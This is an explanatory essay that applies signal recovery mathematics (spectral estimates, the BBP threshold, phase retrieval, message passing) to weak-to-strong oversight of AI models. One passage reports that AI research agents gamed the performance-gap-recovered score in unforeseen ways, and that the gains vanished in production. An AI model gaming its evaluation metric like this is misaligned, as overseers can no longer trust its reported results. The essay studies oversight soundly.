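# What nonconvex signal recovery theory says about amplifying weak oversight

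## Recovering a hidden signal and supervising a stronger model

Signal recovery is a branch of high-dimensional statistics. Its standard problem is to find an unknown direction in a space with very many dimensions from noisy observations that each depend on it only weakly. Statisticians and physicists have worked out, sometimes down to exact constants, how much data this takes and which algorithms can do it. Scalable oversight is the AI safety problem of training a system to behave as intended on work that its supervisors cannot fully check. Both problems involve using many poor observations to get a result better than any one of them. Since 2024, several papers have analysed oversight with the mathematics of signal recovery. How much of that mathematics applies to oversight depends on the details of the set-up.

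### The recovery problem

Take an unknown vector θ* of length one in d dimensions. This is the planted signal. An observer receives n measurements. Each one consists of a vector x, usually with independent Gaussian coordinates, and a number

y = f(x·θ*) + noise.

The product x·θ* is the projection of the input on the hidden direction, and the link function f turns that projection into a label. Statisticians call this a single-index model because the label depends on the input only through one projection. The model is ordinary linear regression when f(z) = z, and the labels are yes or no when f is the sign function. When f(z) = z², the model is phase retrieval, where a detector records the intensity of a wave but not its sign or phase. *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval* (Mondelli and Montanari, 2017) lists X-ray crystallography, microscopy and astronomy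 among the fields where this problem arises.

The quality of an estimate is measured by its overlap with the planted signal, which is the cosine of the angle between them. An overlap of 1 means exact recovery, and 0 means no information. In high dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so a random guess in d dimensions has an overlap of order 1/√d, or about 0.01 when d is ten thousand and 0.001 when d is a million. Repeated guessing is impractical because the chance that a random direction has some fixed positive overlap shrinks exponentially with the dimension (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020, *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*).

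The sample ratio δ = n/d measures the amount of data as the number of measurements per unknown dimension. Weak recovery means an estimate whose overlap stays above some positive constant as the dimension grows. Strong recovery means an estimate whose overlap can be made arbitrarily close to 1. An overlap that stays at 0.05 as d grows counts as weak recovery, and in a million dimensions it is about fifty times the overlap of a random guess.

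A small calculation shows why the ratio n/d matters. Suppose the labels are yes or no, coded as +1 and −1, and chance flips each one independently with probability 0.3. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, begin with the simplest estimator for such data: multiply each input by its label and take the average. Every term in the average contains a small push along θ*, and these pushes add up. Every term also contains random pushes in the other d − 1 directions, and these mostly cancel. The average ends up with a component c = (1 − 2 × 0.3) × √(2/π) ≈ 0.32 along the signal, and a perpendicular part of length about √(d/n) = 1/√δ. Its overlap is therefore

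c / √(c² + 1/δ),

which comes to 0.30 at δ = 1, 0.71 at δ = 10 and 0.95 at δ = 100. Only the ratio appears in the formula. There is also no minimum amount of data here, since any positive δ gives some overlap. Mondelli and Montanari note the same for linear measurements.

Averaging fails for phase retrieval. The inputs x and −x produce the same label, so the pushes along θ* cancel too, and the average doesn't reveal the direction of θ*. The observer can instead pick a loss function, which scores how badly a candidate direction predicts the labels, and move downhill from a starting guess. If the loss is convex, shaped like a single bowl, this descent reaches the bottom from anywhere. But the loss in phase retrieval is nonconvex, so it can have many valleys, and descent can stall in one far from the answer.

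*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli, 2026) counts the false minima of a phase retrieval loss and compares its predictions with simulated gradient descent in 512 dimensions. Some of the minima that trapped the descent had zero overlap with the signal, yet their predicted outputs were close to the true ones. A close fit to the training labels is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the signal. More data removes these traps. In the version the paper studies most closely, by δ ≈ 4.4 every false minimum at zero overlap has gained a downhill direction that points partly toward the signal, and by δ ≈ 7.5 the paper predicts none at all. The derivation is at a physicist's level of rigour, but the simulations agree with it well. *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval* (2016) also shows that a nonconvex problem need not be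 hard, by proving that its loss function very probably has no false minima once n exceeds a constant times d log³ d.

With less data, the starting point matters a great deal. Ben Arous and colleagues divide a run of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the estimate one measurement at a time, into a search phase before weak recovery and a descent phase after it. Except for the easiest link functions, the search uses nearly all of the data. The descent is fast because the overlap is already constant when it begins. This explains a common two-stage method, which Mondelli and Montanari also describe. It first computes a spectral estimate, the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data, and then refines it iteratively. A starting point that already has constant overlap is called a warm start.

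Data can contain a signal that no practical algorithm can recover, because a practical algorithm can need more measurements than would suffice for *some* algorithm, including one that runs for an exponentially long time. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) distinguishes these two requirements for the task of beating random guessing, and Bruna and Hsu report that in many cases practical methods need more data than the theoretical minimum.

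### The oversight problem

Developers steer language models largely by feedback. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training reinforces the outputs they rated highly. Developers often also train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings so that people don't have to provide as many. Training on feedback works when the raters can tell good output from bad. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes scalable oversight as the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* warns that a reward model trained on flawed judgments can come to systematically approve outputs that are subtly wrong or manipulative.

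Some remedies for weak oversight help the judge. In debate, two models argue against each other and a human decides between them. In task decomposition, helpers split a hard question into pieces small enough to check. In signal recovery terms, these methods improve the measurements. Weak-to-strong training leaves the measurements as they are. Developers train a capable model directly on the poor labels and hope it outperforms the supervisor that produced them.

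Here, *amplification* means that outcome, a student more accurate than the supervisor that labelled its data. In an older use, from the researcher Paul Christiano's iterated amplification scheme, it means the step that strengthens the judge before training. The essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses this older sense when it describes weak-to-strong training as Christiano's scheme without the amplification step.

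The standard experiment comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, at OpenAI, who replaced the human with a small model. They fine-tuned the small model on true answers and had it label fresh examples; this is the supervisor. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. A copy of the larger model trained on true answers supplies the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision. Their summary measure is the performance gap recovered:

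PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor and negative if it does worse.

The averaging estimator can serve as a toy student. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and its errors are random. For yes-or-no labels and Gaussian inputs, a student with overlap m answers a fraction 1 − arccos(m)/π of inputs correctly. The ceiling is the accuracy of the same estimator when it is run on the same number of correct labels.

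| Sample ratio δ | Student's overlap | Student's accuracy | Ceiling's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 60% | 71% | about −7 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 75% | 88% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 90% | 96% | 0.78 |

So a simple average can achieve amplification, provided there are enough labels. At δ = 1 the student is worse than its teacher. The PGR in that row is an extreme −7 because the gap it is divided by is little more than one percentage point, which is a good reason to read the PGR alongside the raw accuracies.

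The result changes if the supervisor is still right 70% of the time but applies a fixed wrong rule, labeling by the sign of the projection on a direction 54 degrees away from θ*. The average then converges to that wrong direction, and more data brings the student up to 70% accuracy and no further. With the earlier supervisor, the student approaches perfect accuracy, even though both supervisors have the same error rate. A developer therefore can't tell which case applies from the supervisor's accuracy alone.

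The PGR is now used well beyond the original experiment. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) applies it to the theory of high-dimensional linear regression. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described using it to score research done by AI agents. Two human researchers spent a week on existing methods, with a supervisor of about half a billion parameters and a student of about four billion, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Agents built on the company's Claude model then reached 0.97 after five more days. Anthropic also recorded the agents gaming the score in ways its researchers had not foreseen, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain vanished in production. A PGR near 1 therefore shows success only on the task and pair of models tested. Calculating the PGR also requires true answers, both to set the ceiling and to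 score the results, and a developer doesn't have these for work that nobody can check.

### Matching the two vocabularies

The translation looks natural, and most of it rests on assumptions.

| Signal recovery | Oversight | Standing of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Planted signal | The intended concept, such as "this answer is honest" | Assumption to test: one direction in the student's internal features captures the concept |
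| Input x | The piece of work under judgment | Assumption to test: the student has no influence on which work comes up |
| Measurement | One judgment or label | Holds by definition |
| Link function | How a rater turns quality into a verdict | Assumption to test: nothing except the intended quality sways the verdict |
| Noise | Rater error | Assumption to test: errors are independent of the input and of each other |
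| Initialization by a spectral estimate | Pretraining | Assumption to test: pretraining leaves a constant overlap with the concept |
| Refinement by descent | Fine-tuning on the labels | Both use gradient methods; assumption to test: fine-tuning starts close enough for descent to lead toward the concept |
| Overlap | Accuracy against true answers | Exact conversion in the Gaussian yes-or-no model; an assumption elsewhere |

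The assumptions in the table can fail in ordinary cases. If a rater prefers long answers whatever their content, the link function also depends on a second direction, length. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the outputs that get rated, so the inputs are no longer independent draws. The toy supervisor with the wrong rule shows how much can depend on the assumption about noise.

Some papers connect these two problems more directly than others. Schmidt and Zdeborová (2018), in *Dense Limit of the Dawid-Skene Model for Crowdsourcing*, treated the answers of a crowd of unreliable raters as a matrix plus noise, where each entry of the matrix is a rater's reliability times a question's true answer. Their model has no student. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, studied a supervisor and a student in a Gaussian model with a hidden label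 direction. They proved that when the supervisor is barely better than chance, the student ends up either guessing or almost perfect. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, showed that under stated conditions the preference data used to train language models follow a single-index model with an unknown link function, although the index may be a flexible function of the text instead of a fixed direction. The closest match is *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They model pretraining as a spectral estimate, the supervisor as a direction somewhat off the true one, and fine-tuning as descent starting from the spectral estimate. They acknowledge that the spectral step is a tractable stand-in for what large models learn.

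## The threshold at which a hidden direction becomes detectable

Yao and colleagues' model of weak-to-strong training starts from a spectral estimate, which can fail completely. Averaging labelled inputs gives some overlap with the hidden direction from any amount of data. Without labels, the only trace of that direction may be that the data vary slightly more along it. Below a certain amount of data, the leading eigenvector does not detect this extra variance at all. Mathematicians call the change at this threshold the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Physicists had found it earlier, and *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Edwards and Jones on magnetic systems and by Watkin and Nadal on unsupervised learning.

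### A spike in the covariance

Suppose each of n samples is a Gaussian vector in d dimensions with covariance

I + λvvᵀ.

The unit vector v is the planted signal. The samples x have variance 1 + λ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so λ measures the strength of the "spike". Principal component analysis (PCA), the usual way to look for v, averages the matrices xxᵀ over the samples and takes the leading eigenvector of the result, which is the direction in which the samples vary most.

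This works well with few dimensions and many samples. When n and d are comparable, noise alone produces directions with high sample variance. If λ = 0, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the sample eigenvalues spread over a band from (1 − 1/√δ)² to (1 + 1/√δ)². At δ = 4 the band runs from 0.25 to 2.25, so some direction looks more than twice as variable as it is.

The top eigenvector has overlap with v only if the spike pushes an eigenvalue out of the band. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that this happens when

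λ > 1/√δ.

The top eigenvalue then settles at (1 + λ)(1 + 1/(δλ)), and the overlap of its eigenvector with v satisfies

overlap² = (δλ² − 1) / (δλ² + λ).

Below the threshold, the top eigenvalue stays at the edge of the band and the overlap goes to zero. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, give the same expression for the squared overlap, written as (1 − c/λ²)/(1 + c/λ) with c = 1/δ. *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012) credits an equivalent formula to Debashis Paul.

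When λ = 0.5, the hidden direction has 50% more variance than the rest, and the condition 0.5 > 1/√δ requires more than 4 samples per dimension.

| Sample ratio δ | Top of the noise band | Top eigenvalue | Overlap with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.09 | 2.10 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 1.12 | 1.51 | 0.99 |

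At δ = 8 the top eigenvalue is barely outside the band, yet its eigenvector already has an overlap of 0.63. The eigenvalue is also too high, at 1.88 when the true variance is 1.5. Johnstone and Paul call the three distortions eigenvalue spreading (the band), eigenvalue bias (1.88 for 1.5) and eigenvector inconsistency (an overlap that stays below 1), terms that *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) repeats. PCA can't determine the sign of v at any δ, because the covariance is the same for v and −v. Choosing between them requires other information, such as a few labels.

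### Where the threshold comes from

Baik and his co-authors derived the critical value from a long calculation and wrote that they had no intuitive reason for it. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi later gave a short explanation, which is easiest to follow for a symmetric noise matrix. The observer sees

Y = s·vvᵀ + W,

where W is a symmetric d × d matrix of independent noise with variance 1/d in each entry, and s is the signal-to-noise ratio. Such matrices describe pairwise measurements, for example how strongly each pair of people in a network interacts. Schmidt and Zdeborová's matrix of raters' answers belongs to the same family.

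The eigenvalues μ₁, …, μ_d of W fill a band from −2 to 2. Write v_k for the component of v along the k-th eigenvector of W. A little algebra shows that a number z above the band is an eigenvalue of Y exactly when

Σ v_k² / (z − μ_k) = 1/s.

Since v has no special relation to the noise, each v_k² is about 1/d, and the left side is close to the plain average of 1/(z − μ_k). This average falls as z moves away from the band, so it is largest at the edge, z = 2, where it is only 1 because few eigenvalues lie nearby. If s is below 1, then 1/s is above 1, so the equation has no solution outside the band and the signal produces no visible eigenvalue. If s is above 1, the solution is z = s + 1/s, and the squared overlap is 1 − 1/s². The overlap is 0.42 at s = 1.1 and 0.87 at s = 2. The covariance threshold follows from the same argument with a different average.

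By the same argument, the threshold also depends on how the density of the noise eigenvalues falls near the edge. In the two standard models, the density falls like the square root of the distance to the edge, and the overlap grows smoothly from zero. Bocchi and colleagues show that when the density vanishes faster than linearly, the overlap jumps from zero to a positive value. This can happen when the samples carry unequal weights, as they do in the spectral matrix for phase retrieval. When the overlap jumps, informative eigenvectors in finite data appear well before the theoretical threshold, though erratically from one data set to the next. *Overparametrization bends the landscape* (Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota, 2025) reports both smooth and abrupt transitions in the curvature of a small neural network's loss at a random starting point.

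### Detecting a signal, estimating it, and estimating it well

Strictly, detection means deciding whether there is a spike at all, with an error probability that goes to zero as the dimension grows. Weak and strong recovery mean estimating the spike's direction. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2018) treats detection and weak recovery as separate questions that could in general have different answers. For PCA in these models, both become possible at the BBP threshold, which is probably why people often mix up the terms when they call a signal above it "detectable".

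Some evidence of a spike exists even below the threshold. The spike makes the samples slightly longer on average, so an observer can test for it by adding up their squared lengths. With λ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the spike raises this total by half a standard deviation. The test therefore does better than chance, but it doesn't become reliable as d grows, and the total contains no information about the direction of v.

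Strong recovery takes far more data than weak recovery. In the example, weak recovery begins just above 4 samples per dimension, an overlap of 0.9 takes about 30, and 0.99 takes about 300. Johnstone and Lu proved that PCA recovers the direction fully if and only if d/n goes to zero, a result that *Sparse Principal Component Analysis via Wavelets for Distributed Data* (2026) restates. So at any fixed sample ratio, the overlap has a ceiling below 1. That may be acceptable when the estimate is only a warm start, but not when it is itself the test of whether an answer is honest.

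### When other methods can beat PCA

PCA uses no prior knowledge about v. Perry and colleagues show that if the observer has none, no test, however slow, can reliably detect a spike below the threshold. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin had already proved this for positive spikes in the covariance model. More surprisingly, the threshold for a positive spike stays the same even if the observer knows that every entry of v is +1/√d or −1/√d. That knowledge still helps above the threshold, where an algorithm called approximate message passing estimates v better than the top eigenvector does.

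Knowing that v is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, can reduce the number of samples needed to detect it. Suppose d = 10,000 and λ = 0.5, so that PCA needs more than 40,000 samples. If v has four nonzero entries of equal size, those four coordinates have variance 1.125 and the rest have variance 1. With 20,000 samples, the standard error of a measured variance is about 0.01, so the four coordinates are about twelve standard errors above the rest. Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, proposed selecting a small set of variables before running PCA. In this example, their method would find the signal with half the data that ordinary PCA requires.

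If v is spread over 300 coordinates, each gains less than 0.002 in variance, a small fraction of the standard error, and selection fails. But a theorem of Perry and colleagues implies that a search through every possible v can still detect a spike with 3% nonzero entries of equal size once there are about 3.3 samples per dimension. In 10,000 dimensions, that search would have to try more than 10⁶⁰⁰ candidates.

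A range like this, where the data suffice but no known fast algorithm finds the signal, is called an information–computation gap. The hardness is usually a conjecture, supported by the failure of every fast method tried or analysed. For the symmetric matrix, Perry and colleagues report that weak recovery below s = 1 becomes possible in principle once fewer than about 9% of the entries are nonzero. They also report a conjecture by Lesieur, Krzakala and Zdeborová that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect or recover anything there.

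A gap can also occur without sparsity. Ros (2025), in *High-dimensional random landscapes*, compares denoising a matrix with denoising a tensor, an array with three or more indices. The matrix's likelihood landscape consists of saddles, which descent can leave, while the tensor's has exponentially many local minima that trap descent. Prior knowledge doesn't always create a gap: *No Statistical-Computational Gap in Spiked Matrix Models with Generative Network Priors* finds none when the signal is an output of a generative neural network. For oversight, the possibility of a gap means that enough labels to determine the intended concept can still be too few for ordinary training to find it.

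### Less convenient noise

The original theorem covers complex Gaussian data with at least one sample per dimension, and Baik and his co-authors only conjectured the same critical value for real data. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved the eigenvalue threshold for real and complex data at any sample ratio. The data need not be Gaussian, but they must be linear mixtures of independent entries with a finite fourth moment, which rules out very heavy tails. Their simulations suggest that the theory works at modest sizes. With two large population eigenvalues of 3 and 4 and two samples per dimension, the predicted top two sample eigenvalues are 3.75 and 4.67. Data built from random ±1 entries gave 3.76 and 4.67 in 1,000 dimensions, and 3.62 and 4.71 in 100.

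Non-Gaussian noise makes detection easier, though not with plain PCA. If the noise in a symmetric matrix has density p, Perry and colleagues rescale the entries, apply the function −p′/p to each one, and then compute the top eigenvector. This lowers the signal-to-noise threshold from 1 to 1/√F, where F is the Fisher information of the noise. F equals 1 for Gaussian noise and exceeds 1 for any other smooth noise of the same variance. In their example, which has two-humped noise and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.9, no eigenvalue stands apart from the rest until the entries are transformed, and then one clearly does.

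The threshold depends more on how evenly the noise is spread than on the distribution of its entries. Bandeira, Cipolloni and colleagues (2024), in *Matrix Concentration Inequalities and Free Probability II. Two-sided Bounds and Applications*, proved that the threshold for symmetric matrices stays at 1 when the noise is equally strong in every direction, even in many cases where it is sparse or its entries depend on each other. Their bounds hold for matrices of a given finite size, not only in the limit. For uneven noise, the threshold generally has no simple formula, although transforming the matrix restores a standard transition in one broad class of cases. Ferreira and Metz (2026), in *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model*, let the noise variance differ at random from entry to entry and found that the unevenness can even help detection. They also warn that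 sparse noise can produce a few huge eigenvalues that obscure the signal's.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is the identity matrix in I + λvvᵀ, because the background variance in real data is rarely equal in every direction. *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model* (Bai and Yao, 2008) extends the eigenvalue theory to an arbitrary background covariance, but the threshold then depends on that covariance, and 1/√δ no longer applies.

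### Two spikes

Real data also contain more than one pattern. Suppose a set of answers varies along two perpendicular directions, length with strength λ₁ = 1 and honesty with strength λ₂ = 0.5, and a developer wants the honesty direction. Each direction has its own detection threshold, 1 sample per dimension for length and 4 for honesty. Baik and Silverstein show that the limit of the top eigenvalue depends only on the larger spike. According to Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, an eigenvector whose eigenvalue lies outside the band has, in the limit, no overlap with the other spike.

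| Sample ratio δ | Top eigenvector and length | Top eigenvector and honesty | Second eigenvector and honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.97 |

So the top eigenvector follows length, and more data only makes it a better estimate of length. Its overlap with honesty is zero at every sample ratio. A developer who kept only the top eigenvector would see a large, stable eigenvalue well above the noise and could easily conclude that the method had worked. Unsupervised searches for concepts inside language models also risk finding a prominent feature instead of the intended one.

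The second eigenvector reveals the honesty direction once δ is above 4, but the eigenvalues don't show that this is the direction the developer wanted. They rank directions by variance, and a feature's variance need not reflect its importance. If the two strengths are equal, the theory determines only the plane that contains both directions, and the top eigenvector can be any mixture of length and honesty. If the two directions aren't perpendicular, the leading eigenvectors of the true covariance are already mixtures, so even unlimited data would not separate them. Choosing the right direction takes information from outside the covariance, and in oversight that has to come from the supervisor's judgments.

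## Phase retrieval and the growth of a weak correlation

The covariance matrix of the inputs ranks directions by variance, so it can't show which direction the supervisor's labels depend on. Weighting each input by its label makes that direction stand out. Researchers have worked this out most fully for phase retrieval. The inputs x are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, so on their own they contain no information about the signal θ*. The labels y = (x·θ*)² give the size of each projection but not its sign, so θ* and −θ* produce identical labels. Even a perfect method therefore recovers the signal only up to its sign, and "overlap" in this problem means the absolute value of the correlation between the estimate and θ*.

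### Why a random start gets almost no push

Let m be the overlap between the signal θ* and a candidate direction of length one. If the labels were linear, y = x·θ*, the squared error of the candidate's predictions would average 2(1 − m) over unlimited data. In phase retrieval it averages 4(1 − m²). As m grows, the linear loss falls at a constant rate of 2, while the phase retrieval loss falls at a rate of 8m, which vanishes at zero overlap. In a million dimensions, a random start has an overlap of about 0.001, so the rate is 0.008, which is 250 times smaller than in the linear problem.

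Because the push is proportional to the overlap, descent multiplies a small overlap by roughly the same factor at each step. With unlimited data, the overlap would grow from 1/√d to a constant in a number of steps proportional to log d. Limited data add random pushes in all the other directions, and these can easily be larger than a slope of 0.008. The usual remedy is the two-stage method, which computes a spectral estimate and then refines it.

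### A first guess from weighted inputs

The spectral estimate is the leading eigenvector of the average of T(y)xxᵀ over the measurements, where the function T sets the weight of each one. The obvious choice is T(y) = y. With unlimited data, the average is then I + 2θ*θ*ᵀ, which has eigenvalue 3 along the signal and 1 in every other direction.

Choosing T(y) = y works badly with limited data, because a few labels are very large. Suppose d = 10,000 and n = 40,000. The largest label, a squared Gaussian number, is typically about 18, and each input has a squared length of about 10,000. That single measurement adds about 18 × 10,000 / 40,000 = 4.5 to the matrix along its own input, which is more than the signal's 3, so the leading eigenvector aligns with that input instead of the signal. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proved that with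 this choice the overlap goes to zero whenever n is much smaller than d log d.

Researchers first responded by discarding the largest labels, which reduced the requirement to a constant times d. Mondelli and Montanari then found the weighting with the lowest possible threshold. For real signals and labels with an average of 1, it is

T(y) = (y − 1) / (y + √(2δ) − 1).

| Label y | Weight at δ = 0.6 | Weight at δ = 2 |
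|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.5 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −4.6 | −0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

No label, however large, gets a weight above 1, so outliers can't dominate. More surprisingly, small labels get large negative weights. Earlier methods used only non-negative weights and relied on the large labels to recover the signal. But a label near zero gives an approximate linear equation, x·θ* ≈ 0, in which the missing sign doesn't matter. The signal must then be nearly perpendicular to x, and the negative weight turns the leading eigenvector away from x. Mondelli and Montanari show that methods restricted to non-negative weights can't reach the best threshold.

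That threshold is δ = 1/2 for real signals and δ = 1 for complex ones. At the threshold, 1/δ equals the average of (E[z² | y] − 1)², where z is the projection x·θ*. This average measures how far a label shifts the expected squared projection from its usual value of 1. In real phase retrieval without noise, the label is the squared projection, so the average is the variance of a squared Gaussian, which is 2. In the complex case the variance is 1. Mondelli and Montanari's intuition for the doubled threshold is that a complex signal has twice as many unknowns for the same number of equations.

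They also proved that no estimator, however long it runs, achieves a positive overlap below these thresholds as the noise vanishes, if the observer knows nothing about the signal in advance. Phase retrieval therefore has no information–computation gap for weak recovery, but some other labels do. Mondelli and Montanari construct a yes-or-no label whose probability peaks at projections of intermediate size, tuned so that neither answer changes the expected squared projection. The formula then gives an infinite threshold, so no weighting works at any δ, although a finite amount of data contains enough information.

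The proofs assume Gaussian inputs, but the weighting also helped in a more realistic test. Mondelli and Montanari simulated diffraction measurements of a photograph of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*, and their method gave a good estimate of the image at δ = 4. The earlier method, which discards large labels and leaves the others unchanged, needed δ = 12 for a similar result. Their formula minimises the amount of data at which the overlap first becomes positive. It is not guaranteed to give the highest overlap when data are plentiful, though it also did well in that case in their simulations.

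### Why refinement works from a good start

An estimate with an overlap of 0.5 is a poor image, and the second stage has to improve it. Common choices for this stage are Wirtinger flow, which is gradient descent on the squared error adapted to complex numbers, and approximate message passing. Researchers usually analyse both from a starting point that has some overlap with the signal. Such a starting point is enough for gradient descent if it lies in the signal's basin, the region from which descent moves toward the signal.

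Kovačević and colleagues give a condition that makes the idea of a basin precise. Write G(θ) for the gradient of the loss at θ. In the region around the signal that they study,

G(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ α‖θ − θ*‖²

for some constant α > 0. Descent moves along −G, so the condition means that every step points partly toward θ*, and that this component is at least proportional to the remaining distance. With small enough steps, the distance to the signal therefore shrinks by a constant factor each time. The loss doesn't have to be convex for this. It can curve the wrong way in some directions, provided that the downhill direction −G always points partly toward the signal. Outside the region, nothing guarantees that a step helps.

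The condition can fail even close to the signal if there are too few data or the labels are too uneven. Kovačević and colleagues prove that it holds for labels capped at a constant. For plain squared labels at a fixed sample ratio, they note that the loss stays highly nonconvex near the signal, which has prevented a proof of exact recovery. In *Learning single index model with gradient descent*, Chen and Shen (2025) instead calculate the path of gradient descent from a spectral start in the high-dimensional limit, with noiseless phase retrieval as their worked example.

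### Message passing from a random start

A spectral start has to be designed for the problem. Chen, Shen and Xu (2026) proved in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* that message passing doesn't need one, because it reaches the same thresholds from a random start.

The algorithm alternates between an estimate of the signal and the n projections that the estimate implies. In each round it compares those projections with the labels and uses the mismatch to update the estimate. Every round uses the same data, so part of each update merely echoes earlier estimates. A correction, which physicists call the Onsager term, subtracts the echo. What remains has a simple form:

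estimate ≈ ρ·(signal) + Gaussian noise of fixed size.

The overlap is ρ/√(1 + ρ²) when the signal and noise are scaled to the same length. When ρ is small, the overlap is nearly equal to ρ, which starts at about 1/√d.

In the early rounds, ρ follows

ρ(t+1) ≈ √(2δ)·ρ(t) + noise of variance 5/d.

The factor √(2δ) comes from the size of the signal relative to the noise. At this stage the algorithm weights each measurement in proportion to y − 1. In the sum over the data, the part along the signal is 2δ·ρ and the random part has size √(2δ). The algorithm then divides by √(2δ) to give the random part size 1, so the part along the signal becomes √(2δ)·ρ. When δ is above 1/2, the factor exceeds 1 and the overlap can grow.

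At first the noise matters as much as the signal. In a million dimensions, ρ starts near 0.001 and the noise in one round has a standard deviation of about 0.0022, so chance can reverse the sign of ρ or reduce it to almost zero. But noise also creates overlap by chance, and later rounds multiply that overlap too. Chen and colleagues show that within a number of rounds proportional to log n, ρ very probably reaches about n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 0.03 for a million measurements. After that, the noise is too small to stop the growth, and ρ increases exponentially until it reaches a constant size.

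The growth then slows, and where it ends depends on the amount of data. Between δ = 1/2 and about 1.13, ρ settles at a fixed value. Above that range no such value exists, so ρ keeps growing and the overlap approaches 1. The table gives the number of rounds needed to raise the overlap from 0.001 to 0.1, ignoring the noise and the slowdown near the plateau. The first three plateaus are approximate numerical solutions of Chen and colleagues' recursion, and the last is the value they report.

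| Sample ratio δ | Growth factor √(2δ) | Rounds from 0.001 to 0.1 | Final overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 51 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.26 | 20 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 14 | 0.70 |
| just below 1.13 | 1.50 | 12 | 0.92 |

At the same growth rates, the overlap would reach 0.5 after about 68 rounds at δ = 0.6 and 18 at δ = 1, but the run at δ = 0.6 levels off at 0.23. Someone who extrapolated from its first 50 rounds would expect full recovery soon. Chen and colleagues followed the plateau for on the order of n^(1/3) rounds, again up to logarithmic factors. The overlap stayed the same through these repeated passes over the same data, though more data would raise it.

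This result is encouraging for weak oversight because a learner can build on a very weak correlation, provided that each round multiplies the correlation by a factor above one and the noise is fresh in each round or behaves as though it were. The Onsager term ensures the second condition here, where the inputs are Gaussian and the labels follow a known rule exactly. The argument doesn't cover a supervisor who makes the same mistake on the same kind of input, since that mistake would push the learner in the same direction every round. Even when both conditions hold, a partial plateau is normal, so a student that improves on its supervisor and then stops improving may have no fault in its training.

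The recursion also determines when a better start would help. For δ up to 1/2, it shrinks every overlap to zero, even a large one. Between 1/2 and 1, warm and random starts end at the same plateau. The start affects the outcome only when δ is between 1 and about 1.13. In that range the recursion has a second, unstable fixed point above the plateau. A run that begins above this point reaches full recovery, while a random start on the same data gets stuck. So for this algorithm a warm start can replace some data, but only within a narrow range. This conclusion assumes that the algorithm uses the warm start only to initialize the run. A method that also kept it as separate evidence about the signal would not have to lose that information.

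The random start and the spectral start are closely related. While ρ is small, the rounds of message passing approximately compute the leading eigenvector of Mondelli and Montanari's matrix, with their optimal weighting, and later rounds refine that estimate. Chen and colleagues' proof covers only Gaussian inputs, but they saw the same thresholds in simulations with inputs made of random ±1 entries. They leave open the exact thresholds for other methods that start at random, including gradient descent.

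### Gradient descent from a random start

The results for gradient descent are less exact than those for message passing, but they are closer to practice because developers train models with variants of gradient descent. Kovačević and colleagues compare two ways of using the data. One-pass stochastic gradient descent uses each measurement once and needs on the order of d log d measurements for labels of this kind, at least with the step sizes that existing analyses allow. Full-batch descent uses all the data at every step.

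Reusing the data doesn't help by itself. Kovačević and colleagues study a loss that falls as predictions correlate more strongly with the labels. For plain squared labels, descending this loss amounts to computing the leading eigenvector with T(y) = y. As above, the largest labels dominate, so below about d log d measurements the overlap goes to zero however long the descent runs. Once they cap the labels and predictions at a constant, full-batch descent from a random start achieves weak recovery with a constant times d measurements. One-pass descent with the same cap still needs the extra factor of log d, which is about 14 in a million dimensions.

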